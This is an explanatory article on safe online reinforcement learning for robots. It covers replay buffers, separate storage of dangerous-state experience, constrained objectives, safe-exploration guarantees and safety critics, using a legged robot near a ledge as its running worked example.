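# Safe online learning in robots: storing experience of dangerous states separately

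## How a robot learns from stored experience

Safe online learning aims to keep falls, collisions and breakages rare while a robot updates its behaviour from experience it gathers in operation, normally on the physical machine. The robot tries actions and records what follows, so some of its records come from an accident or the moments before it. Many methods store these records in a separate memory, so designers can choose which part of the control system learns from them and how often.

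Storing experience of dangerous states separately controls what the robot learns from them. The harm the robot does while learning depends instead on controllers or people who take over, checks that block an action before the motors carry it out, and limits on force and speed.

Most of these methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error against a numerical score.

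### A legged robot and a ledge

Suppose a small four-legged robot has to learn to cross a yard with a ledge partway across, where the ground drops away. The robot could be a Unitree A1, a commercial model. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith, Kostrikov and Levine (2022) trained one to walk from scratch on foam mats, a mattress, bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail.

The *state* is what the robot observes at one instant. For the A1, it consisted of the body's tilt, its turning and forward speed, the angles and speeds of the joints, which feet touched the ground, and the previous action. The ledge robot also needs to measure its distance to the edge, whereas the A1 did not sense what lay ahead of it. An *action* is one command to the motors, in this case target positions for 12 joints, sent 20 times a second. The *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that maps states to actions.

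After every action, the robot receives a *reward*, which is a single number. The A1's reward was 1 when its forward speed was between a target and twice that target, and it fell as the speed moved further outside that range. Turning reduced the reward slightly. An *episode* is a period of operation between resets. The A1's episodes ended when its body rolled or pitched more than 30 degrees, and a separate policy then stood it up again.

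### One update in numbers

The robot needs to estimate an action's long-term value, since a step towards the ledge earns the same reward as a step anywhere else. The value function Q(s,a) is the total future reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as it can afterwards. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ, so later rewards count for a little less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 10.

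Q-learning, the classic method for estimating these values, corrects one of them after each step. Szlak and Shamir (2021), in *Replay For Safety*, write the correction as

new Q(s,a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s,a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′,a′))

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions available there, and the step size α sets how far one experience moves the estimate. If the episode ends at s′, the term with the maximum drops out.

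Suppose the robot is at the edge and can either step forward (current estimated value 6) or turn aside (current estimated value 5). It steps forward and falls, which ends the episode. The designers score a fall at −10. With a learning rate of α = 0.1, the new value of stepping forward is 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × (−10) = 4.4. This is below 5, so after one fall the robot prefers to turn aside at that spot.

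The drop in value spreads backwards slowly. The best value at the edge has just fallen from 6 to 5. One step earlier, walking forward has a value of 7 and earns a reward of 1, so the update lowers its value only slightly, to 0.9 × 7 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 5) = 6.85. The robot needs many more passes over the same events before the drop shows in the values several steps back, where turning would be easier.

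A real robot never meets exactly the same state twice, and its joint targets vary continuously, so a table cannot hold a value for every state and action. Instead, a neural network called the critic estimates Q, and training adjusts its weights to shrink the squared gap between its estimate and the bracketed target in the formula. The policy network is then adjusted to favour actions that the critic scores higher. Smith and colleagues ran 20 critic updates and one policy update in the 0.05 seconds between actions. The critic also generalises, so a fall at one point of the ledge lowers its estimates at similar points, including safe ones that are only superficially similar.

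### The replay buffer

To learn from an experience more than once, a robot has to store it. This idea, called experience replay, goes back to *Self-Improving Reactive Agents Based On Reinforcement Learning, Planning and Teaching* (Lin, 1992). Lin objected that the learning methods of the day used each experience once and threw it away. He thought this was wasteful because some experiences are rare and others involve damage, so his argument for experience replay already included a reason to keep records of danger.

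His test was a simulated grid of 25 by 25 cells with food, obstacles and four pursuing enemies. The learner lost 1 point for dying and gained 0.4 for each piece of food. After each game it replayed several of the latest 100 games (12 at first, falling to 4), with a strong preference for the newest. It replayed each game backwards, so in the ledge example, the value at the edge would already have dropped when the learner used it to update the previous step.

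Each stored record, a *transition*, holds a state, an action, the reward and the next state. Safety methods often add a cost that marks a failure. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) gave the memory its modern form in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained a network on seven video games. Their *replay buffer* held the latest million frames, and each update drew a *minibatch* of 32 transitions with equal probability. Random drawing breaks up runs of nearly identical consecutive steps, which would otherwise bias the network towards the learner's current behaviour. Once the buffer is full, each new transition overwrites the oldest (first in, first out). According to *Endpoint Replay* by Panahi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026), nearly every deep learning method of this family still uses the same procedure, including the buffer size of one million.

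Mnih and colleagues acknowledged that such a memory treats important and unimportant transitions alike. If the robot falls from a ledge 10 times in 20,000 steps, a minibatch of 32 contains on average 0.016 of those falls, so a fall appears in roughly one update out of 60. Deletion matters only in longer runs. At 20 steps a second, a buffer of a million transitions takes about 14 hours to fill, so a short training run loses nothing. A robot that works for weeks will lose the record of each fall about 14 operating hours after it happened. If it has learned to avoid the edge by then, no new falls replace the old ones, and the memory no longer contains the experience that kept the values at the edge low.

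*Prioritized Experience Replay* (2015) proposed drawing transitions more often when the critic's prediction for them is far off. This helps with rare surprises, but once the critic predicts a fall correctly, the error is small and the fall is drawn less often, even though falling is still dangerous.

### Why only some methods can reuse old data

An *on-policy* method evaluates the current policy using data that policy has just produced, and discards the data after the update. An *off-policy* method can learn from actions that another policy chose. The Q-learning formula allows this because, for a given state and action, the reward and next state depend on the ground and the robot's body, regardless of who or what chose the action, and the maximum uses current estimates. Data from a fall last week under a clumsier policy is therefore still good evidence about that step, as is data from a step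 commanded by a backup controller or a person with a joystick.

One of Lin's two learners estimated how good a state was under the current policy. When it replayed bad actions that the policy had since abandoned, it underestimated the state's value, so Lin had to restrict replay to actions that the current policy would still choose with a probability of at least 0.2. His Q-learning program worked about equally well with thresholds from 0.1 down to 0.001, but it did badly with no threshold. He attributed this to the network, because long training on bad actions can also lower its estimates for other actions. Off-policy learning such as Q-learning therefore lets a robot reuse dangerous experience, though perhaps not in unlimited amounts.

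He named two further conditions. First, the environment must not change much, as a yard does after heavy rain, or old records become misleading. Second, replay must reflect how likely each outcome is. In his example, an action brings a heavy penalty 80 percent of the time, and a learner that repeatedly replays one lucky escape will rate the action as harmless.

Szlak and Shamir proved that table-based Q-learning settles on stable values as long as the replay probabilities settle, and that the values depend on those probabilities. Choosing which memories to replay therefore also influences how the program behaves. They then had the program replay the worst outcomes it had seen for actions with highly variable rewards, and it learned safer policies in two grid worlds. They did not test the method on a robot. The method is also deliberately pessimistic, so a step that slips one time in ten will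 look worse than it is.

### Simulation and the physical machine

Falls in a simulator do no damage, and a simulator can run thousands of robots at once. Smith and colleagues trained their A1 with 20,000 real steps, which took about 20 minutes including overheads. They compared this with an earlier controller for the same A1 that learned entirely in simulation and used 1.2 billion steps. That equals about four and a half months of walking, which a suitable simulator can produce in a day.

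Simulators get contact, friction and camera images partly wrong. *What Matters for Simulation-to-Online Reinforcement Learning on Real Robots* (As, Tirumala and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 100 training runs on three physical robots whose policies came from simulation. An arm that could lift a cube in the simulator often failed to grasp the real one, and a model race car that parked accurately in the simulator overshot its goal on a real floor. A robot working near a ledge would likewise misjudge where to stop if its simulator had the wrong friction. In the experiments, further training on the hardware corrected much of the error, and after about ten minutes the arm grasped the cube almost every time.

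Robots can collect so little data on hardware that As and colleagues rule out on-policy methods as too wasteful. Reusing old data, they write, often improves efficiency about tenfold. They keep earlier or simulated data in one buffer and new data in another, and sample more from the new buffer as training goes on. They split the data this way because simulated data match the real world imperfectly, not to separate dangerous experience from safe experience. People still had to reset the robots and manage safety.

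### Violations and the constrained objective

A *violation* is any event the designers count as a safety failure. For the ledge robot, it could be a tilt past 30 degrees. A *dangerous state* is one in which a violation has occurred or is likely soon.

Reward alone expresses safety poorly. In early trials, Smith and colleagues measured forward speed in the direction the robot's body pointed. A robot that pitches onto its head moves fast in that direction, so the A1 learned to dive, and they had to measure speed along the ground instead. A penalty for falling helps, but a policy may still score higher by taking a route that sometimes ends in a fall. Suppose a path along the ledge earns 2 points more per crossing than a detour and ends in a fall 5 times in 100. A penalty of 10 lowers the average score by half a point per crossing, so the robot takes the risky path. Only a penalty above 40 would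 change that, and designers rarely know such numbers in advance.

The *constrained objective* states the limit directly:

maximise the expected total reward, subject to P(violation during an episode) ≤ δ

Setting δ = 0.01 rules out the path along the ledge, however much reward it earns. Szlak and Shamir list limits of this type among several established definitions of safety. Another definition optimises for the worst case, which earlier work found too pessimistic in some situations. For example, a robot that plans for the worst possible slip might never leave its starting point.

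To check the limit, the robot stores a safety cost with each transition, 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise. If every episode ends at its first violation, the average total cost per episode equals the share of episodes with a violation. Many methods also use these records to train a safety critic, a network that estimates the probability of a future violation. Estimating small probabilities takes a lot of data. A policy that falls in 2 out of 100 episodes, twice the limit, still has about a 13 percent chance of completing 100 episodes without a fall. Each recorded fall is therefore very informative, and the robot has to record some falls before anyone can say it respects the limit.

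### Four ways to divide the memory

One example walk lasts 100 steps, or five seconds. At step 81 the robot crosses the border of the safe set, which the designers drew half a metre from the ledge. At step 91 a backup controller takes over from the *task policy*, which is learning to cross the yard, but the robot still falls at step 100.

| Division | Criterion | Where the 100 transitions go |
|---|---|---|
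| By outcome | Did the transition lead to a violation? | Step 100, and as many earlier steps as the designers blame for the fall, go to a violation buffer |
| By state | Was the robot outside the declared safe set? | Steps 81 to 100 go to a buffer for unsafe ground |
| By who acted | Did the policy, a controller or a person choose the action? | Steps 91 to 100 go to the controller's buffer |
| By purpose | Which learner will train on it? | The task policy gets steps 1 to 90; a recovery policy, which learns only to return to safe ground, gets steps 81 to 100 |

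Division by outcome has to wait until the walk ends, because the outcome is still unknown at step 81. Division by state can file each transition at once, but its quality depends on where the designers drew the line. Division by who acted is the easiest to record, since the software can track which program or person issued each command. It is also the oldest of the four. Lin let his learner replay a teacher's demonstrations in full if the teacher's actions were known to be the best ones, but the learner had to filter its own games. Division by purpose allows the same transition to be stored in more than one buffer, as steps 81 to 90 are here. Designers can combine the four as they like.

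No buffer prevents a fall by itself. A transition includes the next state, so the robot's computer can store it only after the motors have acted. By the time step 100 reaches any buffer, the robot is already lying below the ledge. Training on the stored transitions can make later falls less likely. During the A1's first indoor training, protection came from dense foam tiles on the floor, a printed shell around the body, and a starting posture that Smith and colleagues chose because it led to fewer failures.

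## Why a learning robot ends up in dangerous states

A robot learning near a ledge can go over it for several unrelated reasons, and only some of them disappear as it learns. Some researchers have proved that a learner cannot avoid safety violations, while others have proved that a robot can stay within a safety limit throughout training, and have tested this on hardware. Both can be right because they make different assumptions about what the robot knows before training begins.

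### Five causes

The most basic cause is that the limits of safe operation are not fully known in advance. Designers can mark a ledge on a map, but the steepest tilt from which the robot can recover and its highest safe speed on wet grass depend on the ground and the condition of its motors. Designers often discover these limits only when the robot falls.

Random exploration is the second cause. To discover better actions, the robot sometimes has to try actions other than the one it currently rates best. A common rule, ε-greedy exploration, picks a random action with probability ε. Entezami, Sahebdel and Gupta (2024) tested learners with ε = 0.2 in *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments*. Suppose the ledge robot uses the same rate on a path along the edge, where one of its four actions steps off. Even if its value estimates are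 perfect, it has a 5 percent chance of falling on each move and a 40 percent chance of falling within ten moves.

Errors in the simulator also lead to falls. A car that brakes from 2 metres a second with locked wheels slides 25 centimetres if the friction coefficient is 0.8, and 41 centimetres if it is 0.5. If a policy learned to brake 30 centimetres before an edge in a simulator that used the higher coefficient, the car would go over the edge on a floor with the lower one.

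Disturbances such as a gust of wind, a loose stone or a passer-by can push the robot off course even if its policy is sound. Suppose the robot's sideways position has a random, normally distributed error at every step, and its planned path stays three standard deviations from the edge. At 20 steps a second, the robot has about an 80 percent chance of crossing the edge at least once in a minute. At five standard deviations, the chance is about 0.03 percent.

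Finally, the policy changes while the robot learns. The A1 updates its policy 20 times a second, so an hour without a fall covers about 72,000 slightly different policies that the robot no longer uses. Training also favours actions that the critic rates too highly, and the critic's errors tend to be largest where the robot has little data. Once the replay buffer no longer holds the old falls, the policy can drift back towards dangerous states.

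These causes need different remedies. A map shows the robot where the ledge is but doesn't protect it from the wind. Staying well away from the ledge helps against the wind, but only if the robot knows where the ledge is.

### Finding unsafe actions by trying them

Without prior knowledge, a robot can learn that an action is unsafe only by taking it. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) accept that a *model-free* learner, which has no description of how its surroundings respond, cannot avoid violations during training, and they work out how few violations it needs.

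The simplest setting has no states, only a list of actions, each with an unknown probability of causing a violation. Under the strictest standard, an action is unsafe if that probability is above zero. The learner keeps trying actions and permanently drops each one the first time it causes a violation. Each unsafe action therefore causes exactly one violation, and the learner never drops a safe action.

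That one violation can take a long time to arrive. Castellano and colleagues count every use of an unsafe action as *exposure*, whether or not anything goes wrong, and they show that

expected exposure ≤ 1/μ₁ + 1/μ₂ + … + 1/μ_M

where M is the number of unsafe actions and μ₁ is the probability that the first of them causes a violation on a given try. An action that fails once in 50 tries adds 50 to the sum. The robot may well use such an action dozens of times without trouble, so a clean record is weak evidence that an action is safe.

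Few real actions would pass this standard, because almost anything a robot does has some small chance of going wrong. But if the designers tolerate a failure rate of, say, 10 percent, the robot will fall more while learning, because one fall is only weak evidence that an action is unsafe. The learner has to run a statistical test to distinguish this rate from a clearly acceptable one, such as 5 percent. If the test may wrongly reject an acceptable action at most 5 percent of the time, the formula in the paper limits the expected number of tries per unsafe action to about 146. An action that fails just over 10 percent of the time could therefore cause about 15 violations before the learner drops it.

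With states added, the learner keeps a table with an entry for each state-action pair. Each entry starts at 0 (no known danger) and changes to minus infinity, which marks the pair as unsafe, if the pair causes a violation or leads to a state where every action is already marked. Suppose the ledge robot has learned that every action on a slippery slope ends in a fall. The next time it steps onto the slope, it can mark that step as unsafe without falling again. The learner never retries a marked pair, so no pair can cause a violation twice.

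Castellano and colleagues prove that the learner finds all the unsafe pairs after an expected number of trials of at most

(L + 1) × (number of pairs / ρ) × log(number of pairs + 1)

L is the longest delay, in steps, between an unsafe action and the first chance to observe its damage, and ρ is the smallest non-zero probability of moving from one state to another. With 100 positions, 4 actions, ρ = 0.1 and L = 3, the upper bound is about 96,000 trials. They describe this bound as loose, so the true number may be far lower.

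The proof assumes a finite number of states and a learner that can try any action in any state at any time. A walking robot has to get to a state before it can test anything there. The number of states is an even bigger problem. Dividing each of the A1's 12 joint angles into only 10 bands gives a trillion combinations, so even one violation per unsafe state-action pair would be far too many. With a table, what the robot learns at one point on the ledge also doesn't carry over to the next.

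### Mistakes that the robot cannot undo

Counting violations makes sense only if the robot can continue after each one. In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) pointed out that most exploration methods relied on *ergodicity*, the assumption that some policy leads from any state to any other, so the robot can recover from every mistake. But a crashed model helicopter cannot take off again by itself, and a small robot at the foot of a ledge may have no way up. Moldovan and Abbeel argued that most physical systems would break before they had explored much.

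Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that if this assumption fails, a thorough explorer will be either destroyed or "incapacitated" with probability 1. An agent is incapacitated if, from some time on, it has no recognisable opportunity to bring about its own destruction. The result applies to any agent that is strongly *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that its behaviour eventually becomes as good as possible from wherever it then is, in every environment that a computer could simulate. This is a lenient standard, since an agent trapped in a pit has to do only as well as anyone could in that pit.

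The proof first shows that the agent has to try everything again and again. Suppose it stopped walking off the ledge after 100 attempts. Some computable environment matches everything it has seen so far but would give it the maximum reward forever once it made a 101st attempt. The agent would miss that reward, so it would not be optimal in that environment. If each attempt has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is at most about 37 percent over 1,000 attempts and 0.005 percent over 10,000.

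The theorem also assumes that no course of action in the true environment yields near-maximal rewards forever (the "No Heaven" assumption), because an agent that found one could stop exploring. However, the three authors say the conclusion holds even without this assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent known at the time. They also prove a slightly weaker result for agents that are optimal only on average over time.

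The result applies only to agents that do not rule out any computable environment in advance and that never stop exploring. It does not cover a robot whose designer builds in the knowledge that nothing valuable lies below the ledge, or one whose policy is frozen after 20 minutes of training. A robot arm in a padded enclosure also loses little by being unable to destroy itself, although Cohen and colleagues argue that for an advanced agent in the open world this would mean a huge loss of ability.

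They propose an agent that never explores by itself but hands control to a mentor, perhaps a person, with a probability that depends on how much it expects to learn. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor and defers to the mentor less and less. The mentor does not have to be an expert, but people must be able to trust the mentor not to cause the disaster they are worried about. The proof also requires that the agent's initial list of possible mentor policies includes the mentor's actual policy.

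Moldovan and Abbeel limit exploration by asking whether the robot can still get back. Their condition is

P(the robot returns to its starting point after recall) ≥ p

where the recall comes at a random time and the designers choose p. The probability covers both chance events and uncertainty about the terrain. A single return policy has to work for all the terrains that the robot considers possible. In one of their counterexamples a way back certainly exists, but the robot does not know which of two routes it is, so they count the trip as unsafe.

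Deciding whether any policy meets the condition is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently, though it makes the robot somewhat more cautious than necessary. In one grid test, the stricter condition overestimated the chance of failure by a factor of two.

They tested the method in a simulation based on height measurements of a two-square-kilometre area of Mars, where a rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees. They scored exploration by how much the rover reduced uncertainty about the heights in 15,000 steps. Without the safety constraint, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 with p = 0.98 and 35,975 with p = 0.70. The constraint helped exploration here because a trapped rover learns nothing more, but setting p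 = 1 made exploration impossible.

The rover also started with a good deal of information, including a rough height map and a model of its own movement, and it could measure heights from a distance. With p = 0.98, planning took about 6 seconds per step, which is practical for a slow rover but far too long for a legged robot that sends 20 commands a second.

### Inferring safety from nearby states

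A robot can avoid a bad spot it has never visited only if something it has already measured carries information about that spot. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, obtain this information from an assumption of smoothness. They suppose that safety depends on a measurable quantity r(s), which has to stay above a threshold h, and that this quantity changes by at most L per unit of distance. A state s then counts as safe if the robot has confirmed some other state s′ for which

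lower estimate of r(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Suppose r is the height of the ground in metres, the robot must not go below −0.1, and the ground falls by at most 0.5 metres for every metre of distance. If the height at one spot is at least 0, the robot can classify everything within 20 centimetres of it as safe. It then walks into that area, measures again and extends the safe area. The lower estimates of the height come from a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts values between noisy measurements and gives an uncertainty for each prediction.

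A ledge breaks this assumption, because the height falls by a metre within a centimetre or two. Turchetta and colleagues acknowledge that the task is impossible without prior knowledge of the safety quantity, and they give a discontinuous quantity as an example. Designers can sometimes solve the problem by measuring the distance to the edge instead, provided the robot has a sensor that can detect the edge from a distance. This quantity changes by at most one metre for each metre walked, so it satisfies the assumption with L = 1.

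Besides smoothness, the method requires a starting set that the designers know to be safe, a finite set of states, and exact knowledge of where each action leads. It only lets the robot enter states that it can reach and return from through safe states. Turchetta and colleagues prove that under these conditions the robot will, with a chosen high probability, never enter an unsafe state and still map, to a chosen accuracy, the whole area it can safely reach.

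In a test on a 120 by 70 metre area of simulated Mars terrain, a rover using this method explored over 80 percent of the safely reachable area without taking an unsafe action. A rover that explored at random attempted an unsafe climb. Another respected the slope limit but did not check for a way back, and it soon got stuck. These runs do not test the theorem directly, because Turchetta and colleagues tuned the terrain model to get both safety and good exploration, and used narrower uncertainty ranges than the proof requires. The ranges in the proof would have made the rover very cautious.

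### Starting with a policy that is already safe

Designers often have a cautious policy that works, if slowly, perhaps trained in a simulator or from old data. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As et al., 2026) uses such a policy as a fallback while the robot learns a better one. Its method, SOOPER, drops the requirement of a finite set of states and works with continuous motor commands.

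The robot gets a budget d for its safety cost over an episode. It also learns a model of its own dynamics, including how uncertain each prediction is. Before each action, the computer adds two numbers. One is the cost so far, and the other is a pessimistic estimate of the future cost if the robot takes this action and then follows the cautious policy from there on. If the total is below d, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise the cautious policy chooses one instead. With a budget of 1 and a cost so far of 0.4, an estimated future cost of 0.5 lets the robot go ahead, while an estimate of 0.7 triggers the fallback. (Later costs count for slightly less, as later rewards do.)

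The estimate is pessimistic because it adds a penalty wherever the model is uncertain. As data arrive, the uncertainty and the penalty both shrink, so the robot is allowed to enter areas it previously had to avoid. The new policy does most of its trial and error inside the learned model, where a simulated run ends as soon as it would trigger the fallback. Bonuses for uncertain areas encourage the robot to collect data where the model is poor.

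Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode, and that the average shortfall in reward compared with the best safe policy goes to zero as episodes accumulate. They assume that the dynamics, rewards and costs change smoothly, with known limits, and that disturbances are Gaussian. They also assume that the model's uncertainty ranges contain the true dynamics and that the cautious policy stays within the budget in every world the designers consider plausible at the start.

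The researchers trained cautious policies under altered physics, then continued training under the true physics in five simulated tasks. SOOPER stayed within the cost limits throughout in all five, and no other method that did so earned clearly more reward. They also ran SOOPER on a real remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five repetitions, the car stayed within its average cost limit during training and finished with roughly twice the reward of its starting policy.

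A limit on expected cost still permits occasional violations if d is above zero. Wendl and colleagues list limits on particular states and learning without resets between episodes as future work. The proof does not fully cover the car, because the software estimated its uncertainty from the disagreement among several neural networks, and the true dynamics may lie outside that range. The car results are good evidence that the method works for one machine and one task, but they do not show that the assumptions hold in general.

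An earlier method, DOPE by Bura and colleagues (2022), also combines optimism about rewards with pessimism about safety. According to Wendl and colleagues, it guarantees safety and an optimal result, but only for small problems with a table of states. DOPE enlarges the set of policies known to be safe before it pursues reward, so the robot may perform badly for a long time, whereas SOOPER does both at once.

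Training a cautious policy can take a lot of data. In one simulated test, Wendl and colleagues trained one on 2 million recorded transitions, which a robot running at 20 steps a second would need about 28 hours to collect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) examines what happens when such data are scarce, and reports that the robot needs enough demonstrations beforehand to learn good safe policies online and that designers have to balance the variety of the data against its quality. If the earlier data contain only one careful route across the yard, the robot has little basis for judging any other.

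### Paying for the knowledge elsewhere

One way to get data on failures is to cause them deliberately. In *Learning to Fly by Crashing*, Gandhi, Pinto and Gupta (2017) flew a drone into objects about 11,500 times. They combined the crash data with data from the safe parts of the same flights and trained a network to steer around obstacles. Researchers at that earlier stage of the field were willing to collect real crashes in bulk because simulated camera images differed too much from real ones. The method is practical only if each crash is cheap, so it suits a drone that can hit a chair thousands of times with some repairs, but not a car or a two-metre humanoid.

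Entezami and colleagues let a learner make its mistakes in a practice area where collisions do no harm. The learner explored a 10 by 10 grid with a moving obstacle freely for 4,000 episodes, taking random actions 60 percent of the time. They used its collisions to train a classifier to recognise situations in which a collision could follow within two steps. In larger grids new to the learner, the classifier triggered a switch from exploration to a fixed safe policy, and they report significantly fewer violations. The classifier was about 92 percent accurate on the practice data, so it still missed some dangerous situations or raised false alarms. The approach also depends on the practice area having the same dynamics as the real one, which a simulator with the wrong friction does not have.

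### Which knowledge replaces which visits

| What the designers have beforehand | Visits the robot can avoid | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A map, or a sensor that detects the danger from a distance | Steps onto ground that is visibly bad | Danger that the sensor cannot detect, such as a slippery patch |
| A known limit on how fast the danger grows with distance | Separate tests of every spot | Sudden changes between two measured points |
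| A cautious policy and a model with reliable uncertainty | Most violations on the way to a better policy | Events that the model treats as impossible |
| A mentor whom people can trust | Risky experiments by the robot itself | The mentor's own mistakes |
| Records of failures from elsewhere | The first fall of each known type | Types of failure that the records lack |

The claim that some visits are unavoidable therefore holds for a robot that starts with no prior knowledge, and it weakens with each row of the table that applies. Prior knowledge mostly addresses the unknown boundary, reckless exploration and errors in the simulator. It also makes changes to the policy less dangerous, as long as the robot checks each new policy against a model or a fallback. The robot can use a good model to decide how much margin to keep for disturbances, but a sufficiently unlucky sequence of events will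 still exceed any margin.

Several of these sources also move violations to another time or place rather than eliminating them. Someone's drone still hit the chairs, and a simulated robot fell many times before the real one took its first step. This is usually worthwhile, because a simulated fall damages no hardware and many robots can use the same records.

The remaining falls tend to happen where the prior knowledge was wrong or missing, so the transitions recorded there contain information that the map, the simulator and the old data lacked.

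## Deciding which experience counts as dangerous

Before a robot can store dangerous experience separately, its designers need a rule for deciding which transitions count as dangerous. A fall is easy to recognise, but the mistake that caused it usually happened some steps earlier. In the 100-step walk that ends in a fall from the ledge, common rules mark between one and twenty transitions as dangerous.

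### Four rules for one fall

The narrowest rule marks a transition only if it ended in a violation, so here it marks step 100. This rule requires little prior knowledge because, as Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning to be Safe*, designers can easily tell when a robot has fallen or dropped something, even if they can't specify in advance which conditions lead to these failures. However, at step 100 the robot can no longer prevent the fall, so the transition contains little information about how to avoid it. Ten falls in 20,000 steps also yield only ten examples.

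A wider rule marks a transition if a violation followed within H steps. With H = 10 it marks steps 91 to 100, and ten falls yield 100 examples. *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli et al., 2016) applied an early form of this rule to programs that play simple video games. After each catastrophe, the program copied the states just before it into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. A separate network learned from both buffers how likely a state was to lead to a catastrophe soon, and the program lowered the value of actions that led to high-risk states. Lipton and colleagues found that a very short horizon did not seem to help, because it marked only states from which the catastrophe was already inevitable.

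Horizon labels also depend on a complete recording. If someone switches the robot off after step 95, nobody knows whether the last nine steps would have led to a fall. *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning* (Mani, Mai and colleagues, 2025) labels states after the episode ends, giving each one the number of steps that remained before the first unsafe state. This preserves more information than a yes or no. But if nothing went wrong, every state gets the maximum value, 40 or 80 steps in the paper's simulated tasks, even if the robot stopped one step short of an unsafe state. *SafeFall* (2025), a method for humanoid robots, divides each recorded fall into a safe, an ambiguous and a falling phase, and leaves the ambiguous phase out of training.

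Designers can also declare a safe set beforehand and mark every state outside it as dangerous. Some methods with backup controllers sort their data this way. For the ledge walk, this rule marks steps 81 to 100. The label doesn't depend on how the walk ends. If the backup controller had saved the robot at step 95, the outcome and horizon rules would classify the whole walk as safe, but the safe-set rule would still mark the steps beyond the border. However, a border based on position alone ignores speed and direction. A robot running towards the edge from 60 centimetres away may be in more danger than one walking away from it at 30 centimetres.

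The remaining rule marks a transition as dangerous if a safety critic's risk estimate exceeds a threshold. Because the critic can evaluate an action before the robot takes it, some methods also use the threshold to decide when a recovery policy should take over.

### How the safety critic calculates risk

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, define the critic's estimate by a recursion that they adopt from Srinivasan and colleagues:

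Q_risk(s,a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × E[Q_risk(s′,a′)]

The safety cost c refers to the state s. If c is 1, the episode ends there, so the second term disappears. The action a′ is the one the policy chooses in the next state s′, and E is the average over randomness in the environment and in the policy's choices. The formula measures the risk of the actions the policy actually takes, because it has no maximum or minimum over actions. That risk may be much higher than the risk of the best available action. The discount factor γ_risk makes violations further in the future count for less. If γ_risk is 1, the estimate is the probability of a future violation.

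Suppose the robot is two steps back from the edge and approaches it. A step forward from the edge always ends in a fall, and turning aside is always safe. At the edge, the policy steps forward half the time. One step back, it does so 80 percent of the time. With γ_risk = 0.9, a step forward has these risks:

- at the edge: 0.9 × 1 = 0.9
- one step back: 0.9 × (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.405
- two steps back: 0.9 × (0.8 × 0.405 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.29

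The real probability of a fall after stepping forward from two steps back is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Discounting over three steps reduces this to 0.29, so with a threshold of 0.3 the software would not mark that step. It would mark only the step forward at the edge and the one before it.

Like the ordinary critic's values, these values take repeated updates to spread back from the fall to earlier states, so a new safety critic may detect danger only at the very edge.

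The discount also limits how early the critic can mark a state as dangerous. *Safe Autonomous Racing via Approximate Reachability on Ego-vision* (2021) reports that Srinivasan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.7. At that value, a fall that is certain to happen in ten steps has a risk of only 0.7¹⁰, or about 0.03. With a threshold of 0.2, the critic marks the last four steps before such a fall, which is 0.2 seconds at 20 steps a second. With a threshold of 0.05, it marks the last eight, or 0.4 seconds.

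Srinivasan and colleagues compared these two thresholds in a simulated landscape, where the learner could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a long detour. It took the bridge when the threshold was 0.2 and the detour when it was 0.05. The racing paper tested this type of critic on a simple system whose true safe region was known. The critic correctly identified most of the safe states, but its accuracy depended heavily on the threshold. Designers therefore shouldn't treat the threshold as a plain probability that they can choose without knowing the discount.

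### Drawing the boundary at dead ends

Because the recursion follows the policy's own choices, a poor policy makes harmless states look dangerous. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery*, tried to remove this dependence by placing the boundary at *dead ends*, states from which every policy ends in failure. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) had already applied the idea to patients, and noted that the states next to a dead end may be the most important to flag because they may offer the last chance to act.

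In the earlier braking example, the dead ends are all the positions within the car's stopping distance of the edge, which is 25 or 41 centimetres depending on the friction. A safe set that ends half a metre from the edge excludes all of these positions, but also some from which the car could still stop.

Zhang and colleagues train a recovery policy and a safety critic together on old data. The critic estimates the risk of an action, assuming the recovery policy takes over immediately afterwards. In the three-step example, a good recovery policy always turns aside at the edge, so the two earlier steps forward have zero risk and only the last one remains dangerous.

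Zhang and colleagues prove that a single risk threshold can exactly separate actions that lead into a dead end from actions that lead to a safe state, provided that nothing happens by chance and every dead end leads to a failure within H steps. With the best possible recovery policy, the first kind of action has a risk of at least γ_risk to the power H, and the second has a risk of zero. With γ_risk = 0.9 and H = 5, the threshold is 0.59. In practice they advise a small threshold, because real robots encounter chance events and critics make errors.

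They developed the method in response to Recovery RL, which they consider too cautious. They compare its critic to a learner driver who has often driven off narrow lanes and concludes that they are dangerous, although an instructor could have corrected the car in time. The comparison is a little unfair, because in Recovery RL Thananjeyan and colleagues define the critic for the task and recovery policies combined, not for the task policy alone.

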